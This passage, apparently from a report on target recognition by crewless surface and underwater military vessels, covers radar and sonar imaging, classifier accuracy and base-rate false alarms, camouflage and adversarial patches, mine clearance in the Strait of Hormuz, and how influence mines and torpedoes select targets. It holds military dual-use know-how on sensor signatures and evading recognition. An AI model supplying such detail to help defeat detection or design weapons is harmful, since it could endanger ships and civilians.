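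An ordinary navigation radar shows a ship as little more than a blob. Imaging radars produce a picture. The finest detail they can show along the line of sight measures *c*/(2*B*), where *c* is the speed of light and *B* is the spread of frequencies in the pulse. A spread of 100 megahertz gives 1.5 metres. A synthetic aperture radar (SAR) on an aircraft or satellite gets detail across the line of sight by combining echoes collected as it moves, as if it had one very long antenna. SAR works at night and through cloud, but a ship that moves during the measurement appears smeared or in the wrong place.

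Inverse synthetic aperture radar (ISAR) uses a ship's own movement to form a picture of it. As the ship rolls, the top of its mast moves faster than its deck, so their echoes shift in frequency by different amounts, and a computer can separate them. The smallest detail the radar can distinguish across the line of sight is about *λ*/(2*θ*), where *λ* is the wavelength and *θ* is the angle, in radians, through which the ship turns during the measurement. At a wavelength of 3 centimetres, a roll of 1 degree gives detail of about 0.9 metres. The picture is poor when the sea hardly rolls the ship, and pitching shows a different outline from turning.

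The European Space Agency tested inverse-SAR processing on satellite images, including a 25-second exposure of the sea off Singapore in which movement had badly blurred a ship. Refocusing the image recovered enough fine structural detail to classify the ship, according to ESA's *Advanced Inverse-SAR processing for characterizing moving targets*. Small USVs rarely carry radars of this kind, so they would usually need a working link to an aircraft or satellite to get such an image.

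A ship's radio emissions are another clue. A receiver can often identify a type of radar from its frequency, the length of its pulses and the interval between them. The receiver transmits nothing, so it doesn't reveal the USV's presence. With an antenna 2 metres above the water, it could pick up a radar on a 25-metre mast from about 14 nautical miles away. A radar that guides missiles is strong evidence of a warship, but a navigation radar is much weaker evidence because warships and merchant ships may carry the same model. A crew can also switch its radars off to hide.

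Crews enter the name and type in AIS broadcasts by hand, so both are easy to falsify. Behaviour is harder to fake. Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, tested whether a port could expose explosive USVs disguised as ordinary boats by comparing the type that a camera reported with the way the boat moved. His program flagged a boat if it was unusually fast for its type, or if it was approaching the defended ship or pier unusually fast. The approach speed is:

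*closing rate* = *speed* × cos *θ*

where *θ* is the angle between the boat's course and the direction of the thing it might attack. A pleasure boat passing a naval pier at 20 knots is nothing unusual, but one heading straight for the pier at that speed is. For pleasure boats, Reifschneider set the limits at 21.9 knots for speed and 10.9 knots for closing rate, because about 95 per cent of real pleasure boats stayed below each one.

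In simulated direct attacks at 15 to 20 knots, the closing-rate check flagged 94 to 95 per cent of boats posing as pleasure craft, while the speed check flagged only about 12 per cent. A boat that stays below both limits avoids being flagged, but it needs at least 31 minutes to cover the last 6 nautical miles, which gives a guard boat time to take a closer look. The simulation added artificial endings to real AIS tracks from one week off the US coast and used AIS in place of radar. The results are therefore better evidence about harmless traffic than about how attackers behave.

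### How accurate ship classification is

Sayan and Ekenel (2025), in *Obstacle Detection and Ship Recognition System for Unmanned Surface Vehicles*, split recognition into two stages. One network found ships, people and other obstacles, and another sorted ships into 26 types. They compared several networks on MARVEL, a collection of more than two million ship photographs. The best one named the type correctly 92.87 per cent of the time and was wrong for about one ship in 14, a good result with 26 types to choose from.

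The winning network was also slower than older designs, even after Sayan and Ekenel brought it closer to real-time use by removing some of its internal connections. They also produced heat maps of the parts of each picture that most influenced the network. These maps can show, for example, whether a network is relying on the harbour behind a ship instead of the ship.

MARVEL's photographs came largely from ship enthusiasts, who tend to photograph ships in good light and at close range. A USV's camera will often have a much worse view. If the software needs a hull to be 100 pixels long, the wide-angle camera in the earlier example would have to be within 1.2 nautical miles of the frigate. A lens with a tenth of the field of view could produce the same image size from 12 nautical miles in clear air, but it would have to be pointed at the ship and held steady on a rolling boat. An accuracy figure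 without a range or a size in pixels therefore doesn't show how early a USV could recognise a ship.

Naming the exact class of a warship is harder than naming its broad type. In *Hierarchical Fine-Grained Aerial Object Detection*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,953 overhead images containing 5,214 ships of 106 classes, such as Arleigh Burke-class destroyers. Their program scored highest, with 82.5 out of 100 for both finding each ship and naming its class. It learned to connect each class with features such as the shape of the bow, the funnel and the type of gun. It averaged 93.9 on aircraft carrier classes but only 60.3 on mine warfare vessels.

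Rare ships cause much of the difficulty. More than 70 of the 106 classes had fewer than 40 examples each, while the three most common classes made up over 30 per cent of all the ships. A navy has even less control over how many examples it can get of enemy ships. Most of the other specialised programs that Zhang and colleagues tested did worse than the general-purpose detectors they were built on.

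In radar images, accuracy falls sharply as the number of ship types rises. Five programs in the survey by Awais and colleagues sorted images from the European Sentinel-1 satellites into three types, and then into six.

| Study | Images | Classes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sayan and Ekenel | Photographs | 26 ship types | 92.9% correct |
| Zhang and colleagues | Overhead, showing detail of 0.1 to 2 metres | 106 ship classes | 82.5 out of 100 for finding and naming |
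| Awais and colleagues (survey) | Satellite radar, about 20 metres | 3 merchant types | 80–88% correct |
| Awais and colleagues (survey) | Satellite radar, about 20 metres | 6 types, including fishing boats | 57–66% correct |
| Awais and colleagues (survey) | Sharper satellite radar | Military or civilian | 96% correct |

At a resolution of 20 metres per pixel, a 200-metre cargo ship is only about ten pixels long, and a small fishing boat may fill a single pixel. One recognition program examined the bow, middle and stern separately as well as the whole ship. Its 96 per cent accuracy in telling military from civilian ships is encouraging, because that distinction matters most for an attack. However, it could still mean that the program misclassified one civilian ship in 25, and only a few such errors would make it unsafe in a busy strait.

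Some software goes further and tries to recognise individual vessels. *Vessel Re-identification and Activity Detection in Thermal Domain for Maritime Surveillance* (Ginige, Gunasekara and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that matches a vessel in a thermal image to an earlier picture of the same vessel. Its first choice was right 81.8 per cent of the time. This could help a USV find a ship again after losing track of it, but a correct match would show who owns the ship only if somebody had identified it the first time.

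### Unfamiliar ships, new sensors and bad weather

Most of these scores come from test images that resemble the training images. For a test closer to real use, Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, trained classifiers on images from one radar satellite and tested them on images from another. The classifiers had to label each ship as a cargo ship, tanker or fishing vessel, and each used one of six large image models that other researchers had already trained.

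One of them scored 64.5 per cent on the new satellite's images, which sounds moderately good. But it had recognised 99.8 per cent of the cargo ships and none of the tankers or fishing vessels. Of the 2,626 ships in the test collection, 1,693 were cargo ships, so a program that ignored the images and always answered "cargo" would also have scored 64.5 per cent. Balanced accuracy exposes this by averaging the success rates for each type:

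(99.8 + 0 + 0) / 3 ≈ 33.3 per cent

When the training and test images came from different satellites, the best balanced accuracy in sorting ships into three types was 45.6 per cent. Guessing would achieve about 33 per cent. When the images came from the same satellite, the best classifier achieved 73.4 and 53.2 per cent. A crewless vessel with a new camera or radar could suffer a similar loss of accuracy, so a navy needs to test the software again after changing the sensor.

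Awais and colleagues also removed one type of ship from the training data and measured whether the software was less certain when shown that type. A score of 100 means that its uncertainty is always higher for unknown ships than for known ones, and 50 is no better than chance. With tankers as the unknown type, the best score from the ordinary confidence values was 42.5 on one set of images, so the software tended to be more confident about tankers than about the types it had been trained on.

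Another measure, the distance between an image's features and the average for each known ship type, did much better on the same tankers, scoring 87.9, but scored only 48 on the other satellite's tankers. The software might therefore give a useful warning about an unknown warship in one sea and none in another, and an engineer could not predict which from its accuracy on known ships.

Software can also be less reliable at recognising individual ships that were not in its training data, even when they are of a familiar type. *Multi-Spectrogram Test-Time Adaptation for Open-Set Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition on Recording-Ordered Streams* (2026) reports that, in one collection of underwater recordings, 74 per cent of the test recordings that researchers could match to a named ship came from ships that were also in the training data. The software rejected 30 per cent of clips from those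 ships as unknown, compared with 45 per cent of clips from new ships of the same familiar types. Overlap of this kind can also inflate results from photographs if pictures of one ship end up in both the training and the test data.

Bad weather changes how even a familiar ship looks in an image. Reifschneider simulated seven changes in viewing conditions, including glare, spray and motion blur. At their most severe, blur and a low camera angle alone made the software miss some boats it had detected in clear images. A camera on a small USV sits low and moves constantly, so it will often produce such images.

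More varied training data should help. *NASTaR* (Hosseiny, Kamirul and colleagues, 2025) presents a collection from another radar satellite, partly because satellites now differ so much in frequency and detail. Faster retraining may also help. According to ASDNews' *LM Revolutionizes Maritime Surveillance with AI-Powered Tech* (2025), Lockheed Martin demonstrated radar recognition software that classified targets in near real time and had tools for quick retraining. But retraining needs reliably labelled images of the new ship, which may be scarce in the first days of a war.

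### The US Joint Staff demonstration

In 2025 the Pentagon's Joint Staff organised a demonstration that linked recognition directly to the movement of armed-style USVs. Three boats from MARTAC, which makes the T38 Devil Ray, patrolled in zigzags with visible-light and infrared cameras and radar. Each carried the Frontline Perception System, recognition software from the California company TurbineOne, according to Ocean News' *The US Navy Breaks New Ground with USV Autonomy*. The software ran on board, so the boats did not have to send video ashore for analysis.

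When the software on one boat recognised a vessel playing the part of a threat, it messaged the other two boats over a radio network. All three then accelerated, overtook the vessel and held a formation around it to simulate an attack. The public accounts mention no human approval between recognition and interception.

The demonstration shows that recognition, communication and steering can work together on real boats, which is more than most classification studies attempt. The published evidence doesn't support Galdorisi's claim, in *U.S. Navy Pushes ‘Edge of the Envelope’ to Enhance USV Autonomy*, that the technology is "field ready". He doesn't report how many vessels the boats met, how many were harmless, or how many the software missed or wrongly flagged. He also omits the ranges, the weather conditions and how the "threat" vessels differed from other traffic.

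It also matters whether the software had already learned to recognise those particular vessels. *USAF Drone Swarms to Receive Cloudless Model-Sharing Software* (Mackenzie, 2024) describes how TurbineOne's system lets users create and refine their own recognition models. This could help a crew facing an unfamiliar enemy boat. It would also let the organisers of a trial train the software on the same boats it was about to meet, and it is unclear from the accounts whether they did.

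Galdorisi, a retired captain who works for a Navy research centre, is more cautious. In AFCEA's *The U.S. Navy Breaks New Ground With Unmanned Autonomy*, he concedes that one successful demonstration is not enough to convince everyone and asks for larger ones. The demonstration supports about level 6 on the readiness scale.

MARTAC has since added another recognition system to its boats. MarineLink's *MARTAC Integrates SEA.AI Maritime Machine Vision on USVs* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company chose SEA.AI cameras and software that classify vessels without a person reviewing the images. According to the announcement, a boat hundreds of miles offshore cannot depend on a remote operator to watch its video. That is a good reason to put the software on board, but without an operator watching, fewer people can notice its mistakes. The announcement includes no error rates.

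### Why most flagged ships may be harmless

Suppose 200 vessels pass a USV and 2 of them are hostile. The software catches 95 per cent of hostile vessels and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others. On average it will produce:

true flags: 2 × 0.95 = 1.9

false flags: 198 × 0.02 ≈ 4

About a third of the flagged vessels are hostile (1.9 of 5.9), so if the USV attacked everything the software flagged, it would attack about two harmless vessels for each hostile one. For the same software, this proportion depends heavily on how many of the 200 vessels are hostile.

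| Hostile vessels | True flags | False flags | Flagged vessels that are hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 4.0 | 32% |
| 20 | 19 | 3.6 | 84% |
| 100 | 95 | 2.0 | 98% |

A demonstration in which half the vessels play the enemy could therefore make the software look far safer than it would be in a shipping lane. Accuracy on a balanced set of test images can mislead in the same way. In the first row, the software wrongly flags one harmless vessel in 50. For 90 per cent of the vessels it flags to be hostile, that rate would have to fall to about one in 940.

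A second look can help a great deal if its errors are independent of those in the first. If the USV acted only on vessels flagged in both looks, these would include an average of 1.8 hostile vessels and 0.08 harmless ones, so 96 per cent would be hostile. But if both looks rely on the same camera and software, both may mistake an unusual fishing boat for a hostile vessel. If the second look repeats every mistake, the proportion stays at a third. A thermal camera or a radio receiver would be a better second source than another video frame.

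Measured false-alarm rates can be much higher than 2 per cent. When Reifschneider flagged boats that failed either of his motion checks, he wrongly flagged 4.9 per cent of all harmless encounters and 12.3 per cent of those with pleasure boats. At the latter rate, if 198 harmless pleasure boats and 2 hostile ones approached a port, about 24 of the harmless boats would set off an alarm. That may be acceptable if an alarm only sends a patrol boat to investigate, but it would be disastrous if each alarm launched a weapon.

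The example depends on knowing how many hostile vessels to expect, but a navy at war has only an estimate, which may be badly out of date. It can still work out how many harmless ships its software would flag on an ordinary day, because ordinary traffic is easy to record. A navy has little excuse for skipping this test, since it requires no enemy ships.

### A ship's type is not its side or its status

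Software can usually recognise only a ship's type, which it uses as a substitute for whether the ship is hostile. The law requires an attacker to distinguish military targets from protected ships and people, and the shape of a hull doesn't always show that difference.

Merchant ships can carry weapons, so identifying a ship's type does not settle whether it may be attacked. *A Wolf in Ship's Clothing*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the Russian cargo ship *Sparta IV* has travelled between Russian naval facilities at Novorossiysk and Tartus in Syria since at least September 2022. CSIS argues that civilian ships supporting Russia's war effort in this way are legitimate military targets. Software that labelled *Sparta IV* a cargo ship would be correct, but the evidence that it may be a legitimate target came from its voyages, ownership and cargo, which a camera on a USV cannot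 show.

Small boats are even harder to identify. Reifschneider notes that the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, have attacked merchant ships using fishing boats like those civilians sail along the same coast every day. Some of the attacking boats carried dummies to make them look crewed. If a navy trained its software to treat that design as hostile, the software would also flag ordinary fishermen, and most of the boats it flagged would be harmless, for the same reason as in the base-rate example.

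A warship's status can also change while its appearance stays the same. A frigate that has surrendered still has its hull and guns. A badly damaged one may be unable to fight, and its crew may be abandoning it. Software could learn to recognise some signs of this, such as a lowered flag, liferafts or a motionless ship, but it would need many training examples of rare events. A crew might also signal its surrender by radio, which image-recognition software would not receive.

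Recognition can also help to protect ships. In *Multi Class Ship Classification of Commercial and Naval Vessels*, Sakthi, Parasher and Datla (2025) trained software to distinguish six types of ship, including medical ships, in overhead images. Their best network reached a precision of about 0.91, at which roughly one in 11 of its labels would be wrong. A "medical ship" label could be a useful extra check if it stopped an attack, but the absence of the label should never count as permission for one.

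### Paint, decoys and adversarial patterns

Crews also try to make recognition fail. In June 2023 satellite images showed that Russia had painted the bow and stern of a frigate, believed to be *Admiral Essen*, much darker than the rest of the ship. The paint was probably meant to make the frigate look like a shorter, less valuable ship to Ukrainian drone operators watching through cameras. Naval News' *Russian Navy Attempts To Disguise Its Most Powerful Warship In Black Sea* left open how well this would work.

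Whether the paint disguises a ship depends on the sensor. Covert Shores' *Russian Navy's Deceptive Camouflage In Black Sea Not Effective Against Infrared* observed that the paint was not noticeable in infrared footage released by Ukrainian military intelligence. Paint doesn't hide a ship's shape from radar either. Naval News' *New Technology Sees Through Russian Attempt to Hide Ships from Ukraine* described software from the company Satim that identifies classes of ship in radar satellite images and is unaffected by the paint.

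Covert Shores' *Russian Navy Deceptive Camouflage* suggested that the paint might be even more effective against AI than against people, who can learn to see through it. That is plausible for a network trained only on images of grey warships, but it is an untested prediction. Retraining the network with pictures of the repainted ships might remove much of the effect. Covert Shores reported that Russia later painted two missile corvettes, *Mytishchi* and *Burya*, in high-contrast patterns like the "dazzle" camouflage of the Second World War.

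Decoys create a target where there is none. A dummy submarine appeared on a pier at a Russian naval base, and British intelligence reported silhouettes of vessels painted on the sides of quays, according to The War Zone's *Submarine Decoy Appears On Russian Naval Base Pier*. British analysts thought the silhouettes were probably meant to confuse the operators of aerial drones. A flat painting should be easy to expose with radar or from a second angle, but a full-sized dummy could deceive several sensors at once. These measures show that the Russian navy takes the threat of visual recognition seriously, but not how many attacks they have prevented.

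An attacker can use a computer to design an adversarial patch, a pattern that looks meaningless to people but disrupts the features a network uses to recognise objects. Reifschneider added such patches to images of USVs and tested them against three detection programs. The patches hid the boat in 18 to 29 per cent of attempts when the attacker knew the program or a closely related one, and in 5 to 8 per cent when the program had an unfamiliar design. None of the 420 attempts to make the software classify a hostile boat as a fishing or pleasure boat succeeded.

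That is only partly reassuring, because each rate came from only 33 to 37 images and nobody tested a patch on a real boat, where spray and movement might weaken it. Better patches may also be possible, since Reifschneider cites an earlier experiment in which a patch made software mistake a car for a bus in over 90 per cent of trials. For now, ordinary disguise seems the bigger problem. A boat that the camera misses still appears on radar, and the mismatch can raise an alarm. An explosive boat that looks like a fishing boat appears on both, and nothing suggests that the label is wrong until the boat starts to move as if to attack.

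## How targets are recognised under water

Cameras and radar, which do most of the work of recognising ships on the surface, are of little use below it. A camera may show an object 20 metres away in clear ocean water, but nothing beyond 1 metre in a muddy harbour. Radio waves fade even faster because seawater conducts electricity. Their strength falls to about 37 per cent over a distance, in metres, of roughly:

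*d* ≈ 250 / √*f*

where *f* is the frequency in hertz. That distance is 2.5 metres at 10 kilohertz and only 2.5 centimetres at 100 megahertz.

Sound travels much further than light under water, and its speed there is about 1,500 metres per second. Seawater absorbs about 1 decibel per kilometre at 10 kilohertz and more than 30 at 100 kilohertz. Higher frequencies give sharper images but have a shorter range, so a sonar designer has to trade range for detail. Mine-hunting sonars often work at several hundred kilohertz, which limits their range to a few hundred metres.

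A submerged vehicle can send messages by sound, but only slowly. An acoustic modem that carries 5,000 bits per second would take about 27 minutes to send a sonar image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels at 8 bits per pixel. The vehicle can report a position and a label, but operators cannot watch its survey live. They usually review the recordings after the dive, so software has to make any decision that cannot wait, such as whether to go back for a second look.

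### Finding a mine by its echo and shadow

A side-scan sonar sends a thin, fan-shaped pulse to each side of the vehicle and records the echoes. Each pulse produces one line of a picture, and the vehicle's forward motion adds the next. A mine on a sandy seabed usually reflects more sound than the sand, so it appears as a bright spot. It also blocks the sound from reaching the seabed behind it, which leaves a dark shadow. The shadow gives the object's height:

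*h* = *HL* / *R*

Here *H* is the sonar's height above the seabed, *L* is the length of the shadow and *R* is the horizontal distance from the sonar to the shadow's far end. If the sonar is 5 metres up and a 4-metre shadow ends 40 metres away, the object is half a metre high. The shadow's outline also helps identify the object, since a cylinder and a cone cast different shadows. A buried mine casts no shadow, and finding one usually requires lower frequencies, which penetrate the sediment.

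The beam of a side-scan sonar widens with distance. At 500 kilohertz, a sonar half a metre long blurs together objects less than 0.3 metres apart at a range of 50 metres, and less than 0.9 metres apart at 150 metres. Synthetic aperture sonar avoids this by combining echoes from successive positions, as synthetic aperture radar does. The finest detail it can resolve is about half the length of one receiving element at any range, so a 6-centimetre element resolves 3 centimetres. For this to work, the computer has to calculate the vehicle's path between pulses to within a fraction of a wavelength, often less than a millimetre.

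In February 2026 a Royal Navy team tested a Gavia survey UUV in the Clyde estuary in Scotland and located objects as small as a starfish and a Wellington boot (Royal Navy, 2026). Sea mines are much larger than either, so in good conditions it is harder to tell a mine from a boulder or an oil drum than to detect it.

Mine hunters therefore work in stages. Software or an operator first marks a suspicious echo, then classifies it as mine-like or harmless. To identify it, a vehicle or diver usually has to approach with a camera or a finer sonar. A diver or a disposal vehicle can then destroy the mine. The Department of Defense describes a Navy project that adds a further stage, in which a UUV uses sonar, cameras and software to assess whether the threat is gone.

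A crewless boat that tows its sonar on a cable can keep a radio link while it searches. The Royal Navy tried this layout with its prototype Apollo, which carried synthetic aperture sonar (Royal Navy, *Autonomous mine hunting technology trialled on the Clyde*, 2024). In six hours, an industry trial surveyed 12 square kilometres at 14 knots, made two laser identification runs and sent a SeaFox disposal vehicle against a target mine that the towed sonar had detected and classified (Shephard Media, *Unmanned MCM capabilities showcased*). Six hours is impressively fast, but one target mine is far too few to estimate how many the system would miss.

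### Measuring what the software misses

Two numbers describe the performance of mine-hunting software:

probability of detection = mines found / mines present

false-alarm density = false alarms / square kilometres searched

Suppose software finds 90 per cent of mines and raises five false alarms per square kilometre. In an area of 12 square kilometres with ten mines, it will find nine on average and report about 60 harmless objects. If each close inspection takes 20 minutes, inspecting the harmless objects alone will take about 20 hours.

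A false alarm in mine hunting wastes time, while a missed mine can sink a ship, so mine hunters can sensibly set a low detection threshold. They can accept many more false alarms than a system that attacks ships, because a false alarm in an attack can kill civilians and is generally worse than a missed target.

Even so, software that finds 90 per cent of mines would miss eight on average in a channel containing 80. To have a 95 per cent chance of missing none, it would need a detection rate of 99.94 per cent. Four independent searches at 90 per cent each would be enough, but three would fall slightly short. Searches along the same heading are unlikely to be independent, however, because a boulder that hides a mine on the first run will probably hide it on the second.

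Rocks cause false alarms because they produce echoes and shadows of their own. Sand ripples and seaweed cause misses by breaking up the mine's shadow. Guerneve, Loizou and colleagues (2024) report in *Terrain characterisation for online adaptability of automated sonar processing* that recognition software for side-scan sonar gets worse quickly on such seabeds. They developed a way for a vehicle to measure the problem during its mission. A program inserts simulated objects with realistic shadows and textures at random places in the sonar image, then counts how many the recognition software finds. Repeating this many times produces a map of where the software works badly.

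In Guerneve and colleagues' example, detection was poor among marine growth and fell with range, as shadows covered more of the seabed. The vehicle can use the map to revisit difficult areas at the end of its mission without asking an operator. They also found that the result depends on the direction of view, so a full assessment needs two passes at right angles. The method seems valuable because it needs no real mines, but the accuracy of its estimates depends on how realistic the simulated mines are. The mission in which the vehicle replanned its route was also simulated.

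The US Navy's software has the same weakness. Navy SBIR's *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, a 2023 call for research proposals, says the software was built for uniform seabeds with little marine life and has trouble separating targets from the clutter that marine life creates. When a bidder asked about future sensors, the Navy replied that it did not expect an algorithm to work on data unlike its training data. A UUV sent to a new sea may therefore need new software before it is of much use.

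### Project AMMO

In 2022 the US Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, started Project AMMO to speed up this retraining. According to Verdict, both organisations were concerned that recognition models were inaccurate and slow to adapt. Latent AI, one of the project's suppliers, quotes Alex Campbell, who leads DIU's work with the Navy, as saying that the models need frequent updates because the seabed of the Red Sea looks different from the seabed off Hawaii.

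AMMO's tools monitor model performance in the field, collect new sonar and camera data, retrain the models and send them back to the vehicles. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that the Navy used the tools at an exercise in autumn 2023 and cut update time by 97 per cent, from six months to a few days. Domino, which integrates the tools, reports in *Mean time to effect* (2026) that retraining takes 6 days instead of 12 months, and installation on vehicles takes 6 days instead of 6 months.

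In April 2026 the Navy gave Domino another contract worth up to $99.7 million. Thomas Robinson, the company's chief operating officer, said that UUVs trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz in a week rather than a year (Stone, 2026, *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options*).

That is a large improvement in speed, which matters when an enemy introduces a new mine. But it doesn't measure accuracy, and Domino's account gives no probability of detection or false-alarm density before or after an update. A six-day cycle also leaves little time to check that a model which has improved on Iranian mines still recognises Russian ones. Larger collections such as *SCTD 3.0* (2026), which draws its sonar targets from real marine surveys, may help with unfamiliar seabeds, but they can't include images of mines that nobody has found yet.

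### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

Iran laid mines in the strait in the spring of 2026. US Central Command announced on 11 April that underwater drones would join the clearance, but did not name the type. DefenseScoop's *Navy to use underwater drones to help clear Iranian mines* (2026) suggested Knifefish, a General Dynamics UUV, as a candidate. In earlier trials off Boston, Knifefish had searched for test mines that were buried, on the seabed or in mid-water, according to Shephard Media's *Knifefish UUV completes contractor trials*.

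In late August Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, declared the established shipping lanes clear and credited divers, Navy SEALs and air power (Schuler, 2026, *U.S. Military Says It Has Cleared Iran’s Mines From Strait of Hormuz*). Crewless vessels also played a large part. USVs and UUVs searched the seabed with high-resolution sonar for four months, according to Stephen N R's *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz*, which draws on Financial Times reporting. When these vessels found a suspected mine, divers could approach it and attach an explosive charge, or robotic craft could destroy it.

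Nobody can work out a detection rate from this operation, because the number of mines laid and the number found are both missing. Slayton (2026) noted in *Navy has cleared mines from the Strait of Hormuz, CENTCOM says* that Central Command did not disclose how many mines it removed. The International Maritime Organization put the number laid at about 80, but Stephen N R mentions only one confirmed sighting, by a Pakistani survey ship in May. American officials believed that even Iran could not locate every mine. When Cooper made his announcement, a maritime security centre was still warning of drifting or uncharted mines in and near the lanes.

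Later traffic is better evidence that the lanes are safe. Schuler (2026) reports in *U.S. Destroys Second Iranian Mine-Laying Drone as Hormuz Threat Persists* that more than 4,000 merchant ships had passed through under US protection by 30 November. Iran claims that several ships have hit mines, but nobody has independently confirmed this. If none did, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about one in 1,300 for the risk per passage. Divers, sonar operators and route planners contributed to this result as well as software, so it is weak evidence of how well a UUV recognises mines by itself.

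European forces have less experience in the strait. In June, Schuler (2026) reported in *Royal Navy Deploys New Mine-Hunting Drone as 15-Nation Hormuz Coalition Takes Shape* that Britain had sent a new mine-disposal system aboard the support ship *Lyme Bay*. In October the British-French mission was still waiting for the fighting to stop, according to Hilotin in *Europe's Navy Eyes Hormuz*.

Crewless sonar search followed by human inspection now merits level 8 or 9 on the nine-level readiness scale. Recognising targets on a cluttered seabed without human review is probably closer to level 6, given the failings the Navy has openly described.

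### Weapons that attack a signature

When a mine hunter's software finds a doubtful contact, a diver can be sent to inspect it. Influence mines and homing torpedoes attack without such a check when a sensor reading meets a preset condition.

| Weapon | What it measures | What it may fail to tell apart | What limits the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic mine | Change in the magnetic field | A tanker and a warship | Sensitivity, location, expiry timer |
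| Acoustic mine | Engine and propeller noise | Ships with similar machinery | Choice of frequencies, location, timer |
| Pressure mine | Drop in water pressure | Large ships of similar size and speed | Sensitivity, location, timer |
| Mine that releases a torpedo | Usually submarine noise | Friendly and hostile submarines | Deep water, areas closed to friendly submarines |
| Homing torpedo | Noise, echoes or a wake | The intended ship and one nearby | Search area, depth limits, short running time |

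A steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field. The distortion weakens with roughly the cube of distance, so at twice the distance it is one-eighth as strong. A less sensitive setting can keep fishing boats from setting off a mine, but it cannot limit the mine to warships. Many warships carry cables that cancel part of their magnetic field, so a tanker may set off a mine that a destroyer passes safely.

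An acoustic mine detects the sound of machinery and propellers. A five-bladed propeller that turns twice a second produces a beat at 10 hertz, which can help tell one kind of ship from another. But the sound changes with speed and load, and the earlier test on underwater recordings showed that even modern software can label a ship as unknown when that ship was in its training data.

A pressure mine exploits the way water speeds up as it squeezes beneath a moving hull. Faster flow means lower pressure:

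Δ*p* = ½*ρ*(*v*₂² − *v*₁²)

where *ρ* is the density of seawater, about 1,025 kilograms per cubic metre. If a ship moves at 5 metres per second and the water under it flows past the hull at 5.5, the pressure drops by about 2,700 pascals, equal to 27 centimetres of water. A swell can produce a change just as large, so designers usually combine a pressure sensor with a magnetic or acoustic one. Requiring two or three signals makes it less likely that waves or a minesweeper's fake signal will set off the mine. It doesn't help much with telling whose ship is overhead.

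Other settings control when a mine can explode. An arming delay gives the minelayer time to get away, and a timer can make the mine harmless after a set period. A ship counter can let nine ships pass, for example, and set off the mine beneath the tenth. This makes the mine harder to sweep but no more likely to hit a warship. The Strait of Hormuz averaged about 138 passages a day in 2025. If two of those had been by warships, a mine that responded equally to every ship would have exploded beneath a merchant ship nearly 99 per cent of the time.

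The main protection for harmless ships is therefore the mine's location. A mine outside a naval base will mostly meet naval traffic, and a published warning lets other ships stay away. On 9 April 2026 Iran warned of mines in the strait and recommended another route, according to Slayton. A warning works only if the minelayer knows where the mines are and they stay there. Moorings can break, so a 1907 treaty requires moored contact mines to become harmless if they come loose.

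NATO's maritime research centre, CMRE, notes that mines threaten both military and commercial ships and rarely comply with the laws of war once laid. It adds that in 1991 a Manta mine costing a few tens of thousands of dollars put the American cruiser *Princeton* out of action. That mine hit a warship, as its owner intended, but many merchant ships would have set it off just as readily.

A mine that releases a torpedo covers much more water than one that explodes in place. An explosive charge that works within 50 metres covers less than 0.01 square kilometres, while a torpedo that can reach targets 1 kilometre away covers about 3 square kilometres, or about 400 times as much. The American CAPTOR, a Cold War mine, held a torpedo in a capsule moored to the seabed and listened for submarines. Its designers tried to make it ignore surface ships, a useful distinction because nearly all submarines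 are military. It could not reliably recognise friendly submarines, so the navy had to keep its own away.

A passive homing torpedo compares the sound that reaches two or more hydrophones in its nose. If two hydrophones are 0.3 metres apart and the target is 10 degrees off the bow, the sound reaches the nearer one about 35 millionths of a second before the other, and the torpedo turns towards that side. An active torpedo sends out pulses and steers towards the echoes, using changes in their pitch to distinguish a moving hull from the seabed. Some torpedoes follow the bubbles in a ship's wake, which merchant ships also leave.

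The German Zaunkönig, a homing torpedo of 1943, armed only after running about 400 metres, partly so that it would not home on the submarine that had fired it. Allied ships towed noisemakers to lure it away. Modern crews can set a search area and a depth limit, and many torpedoes trail a thin wire through which an operator can correct or stop them. Even without a wire, a torpedo runs only a short distance, so the only ships it can home on by mistake are those within a few miles.

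### Armed vehicles that travel and wait

Newer UUVs could combine a mine's ability to wait for a target with a ship's range. The US Navy has planned to use Orca to lay Hammerhead, a moored mine that releases a torpedo against submarines. Orca would need to navigate well but would hardly need to recognise anything, because the mine senses the target. Iran seems to have tried something similar on the surface. On 29 November and 3 December 2026, US aircraft destroyed two Iranian USVs that Central Command described as trying to lay mines in the strait. In *US blows up Iranian drone in struggle against magnetic mines*, Fletcher (2026) identified the mines in that campaign as magnetic. Such mines would have selected their targets by magnetic sensing, whether or not operators steered the boats.

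According to marineforum, Russia has been developing a nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead and a range of 10,000 miles. It could lie in wait for months after its mother ship released it. To attack a port or a city, such a weapon would need a position more than the ability to recognise ships. Marineforum also describes Chinese plans for UUVs that could stay submerged for months.

Little is publicly known about how well any armed UUV recognises a moving ship. Neither the plans for Orca nor the descriptions of the Russian and Chinese vehicles include a detection rate or false-alarm count. Their makers may have good classified results, but the public research gives reasons for doubt. A UUV waiting in a shipping lane would have to recognise vessels mainly by sound amid merchant traffic, and cope with ships it has never heard before. It could raise a mast with a camera or radio to check,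 at the risk of revealing its position.

Distance and time also weaken the safeguards that made older weapons tolerable. A crew firing a torpedo knows roughly which ships are nearby, but a commander who launches a UUV may be approving an attack on ships that will arrive two months later. A moored mine stays where its owner charted it, whereas a UUV that travels 1,000 nautical miles with an error of 1 per cent of the distance could end up 10 miles from its assigned area unless it corrects its position on the way. The shipping lanes in the Strait of Hormuz are 2 miles wide, so an error of that size could put the vehicle among ships that nobody meant to attack.

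## From a recognised target to a weapon fired

Once a ship has been correctly labelled, a person or a program still has to judge it hostile and approve force against it before an attack can start. The crewless vessel then has to aim and fire a weapon or steer itself into the ship, and somebody has to find out whether the attack worked.

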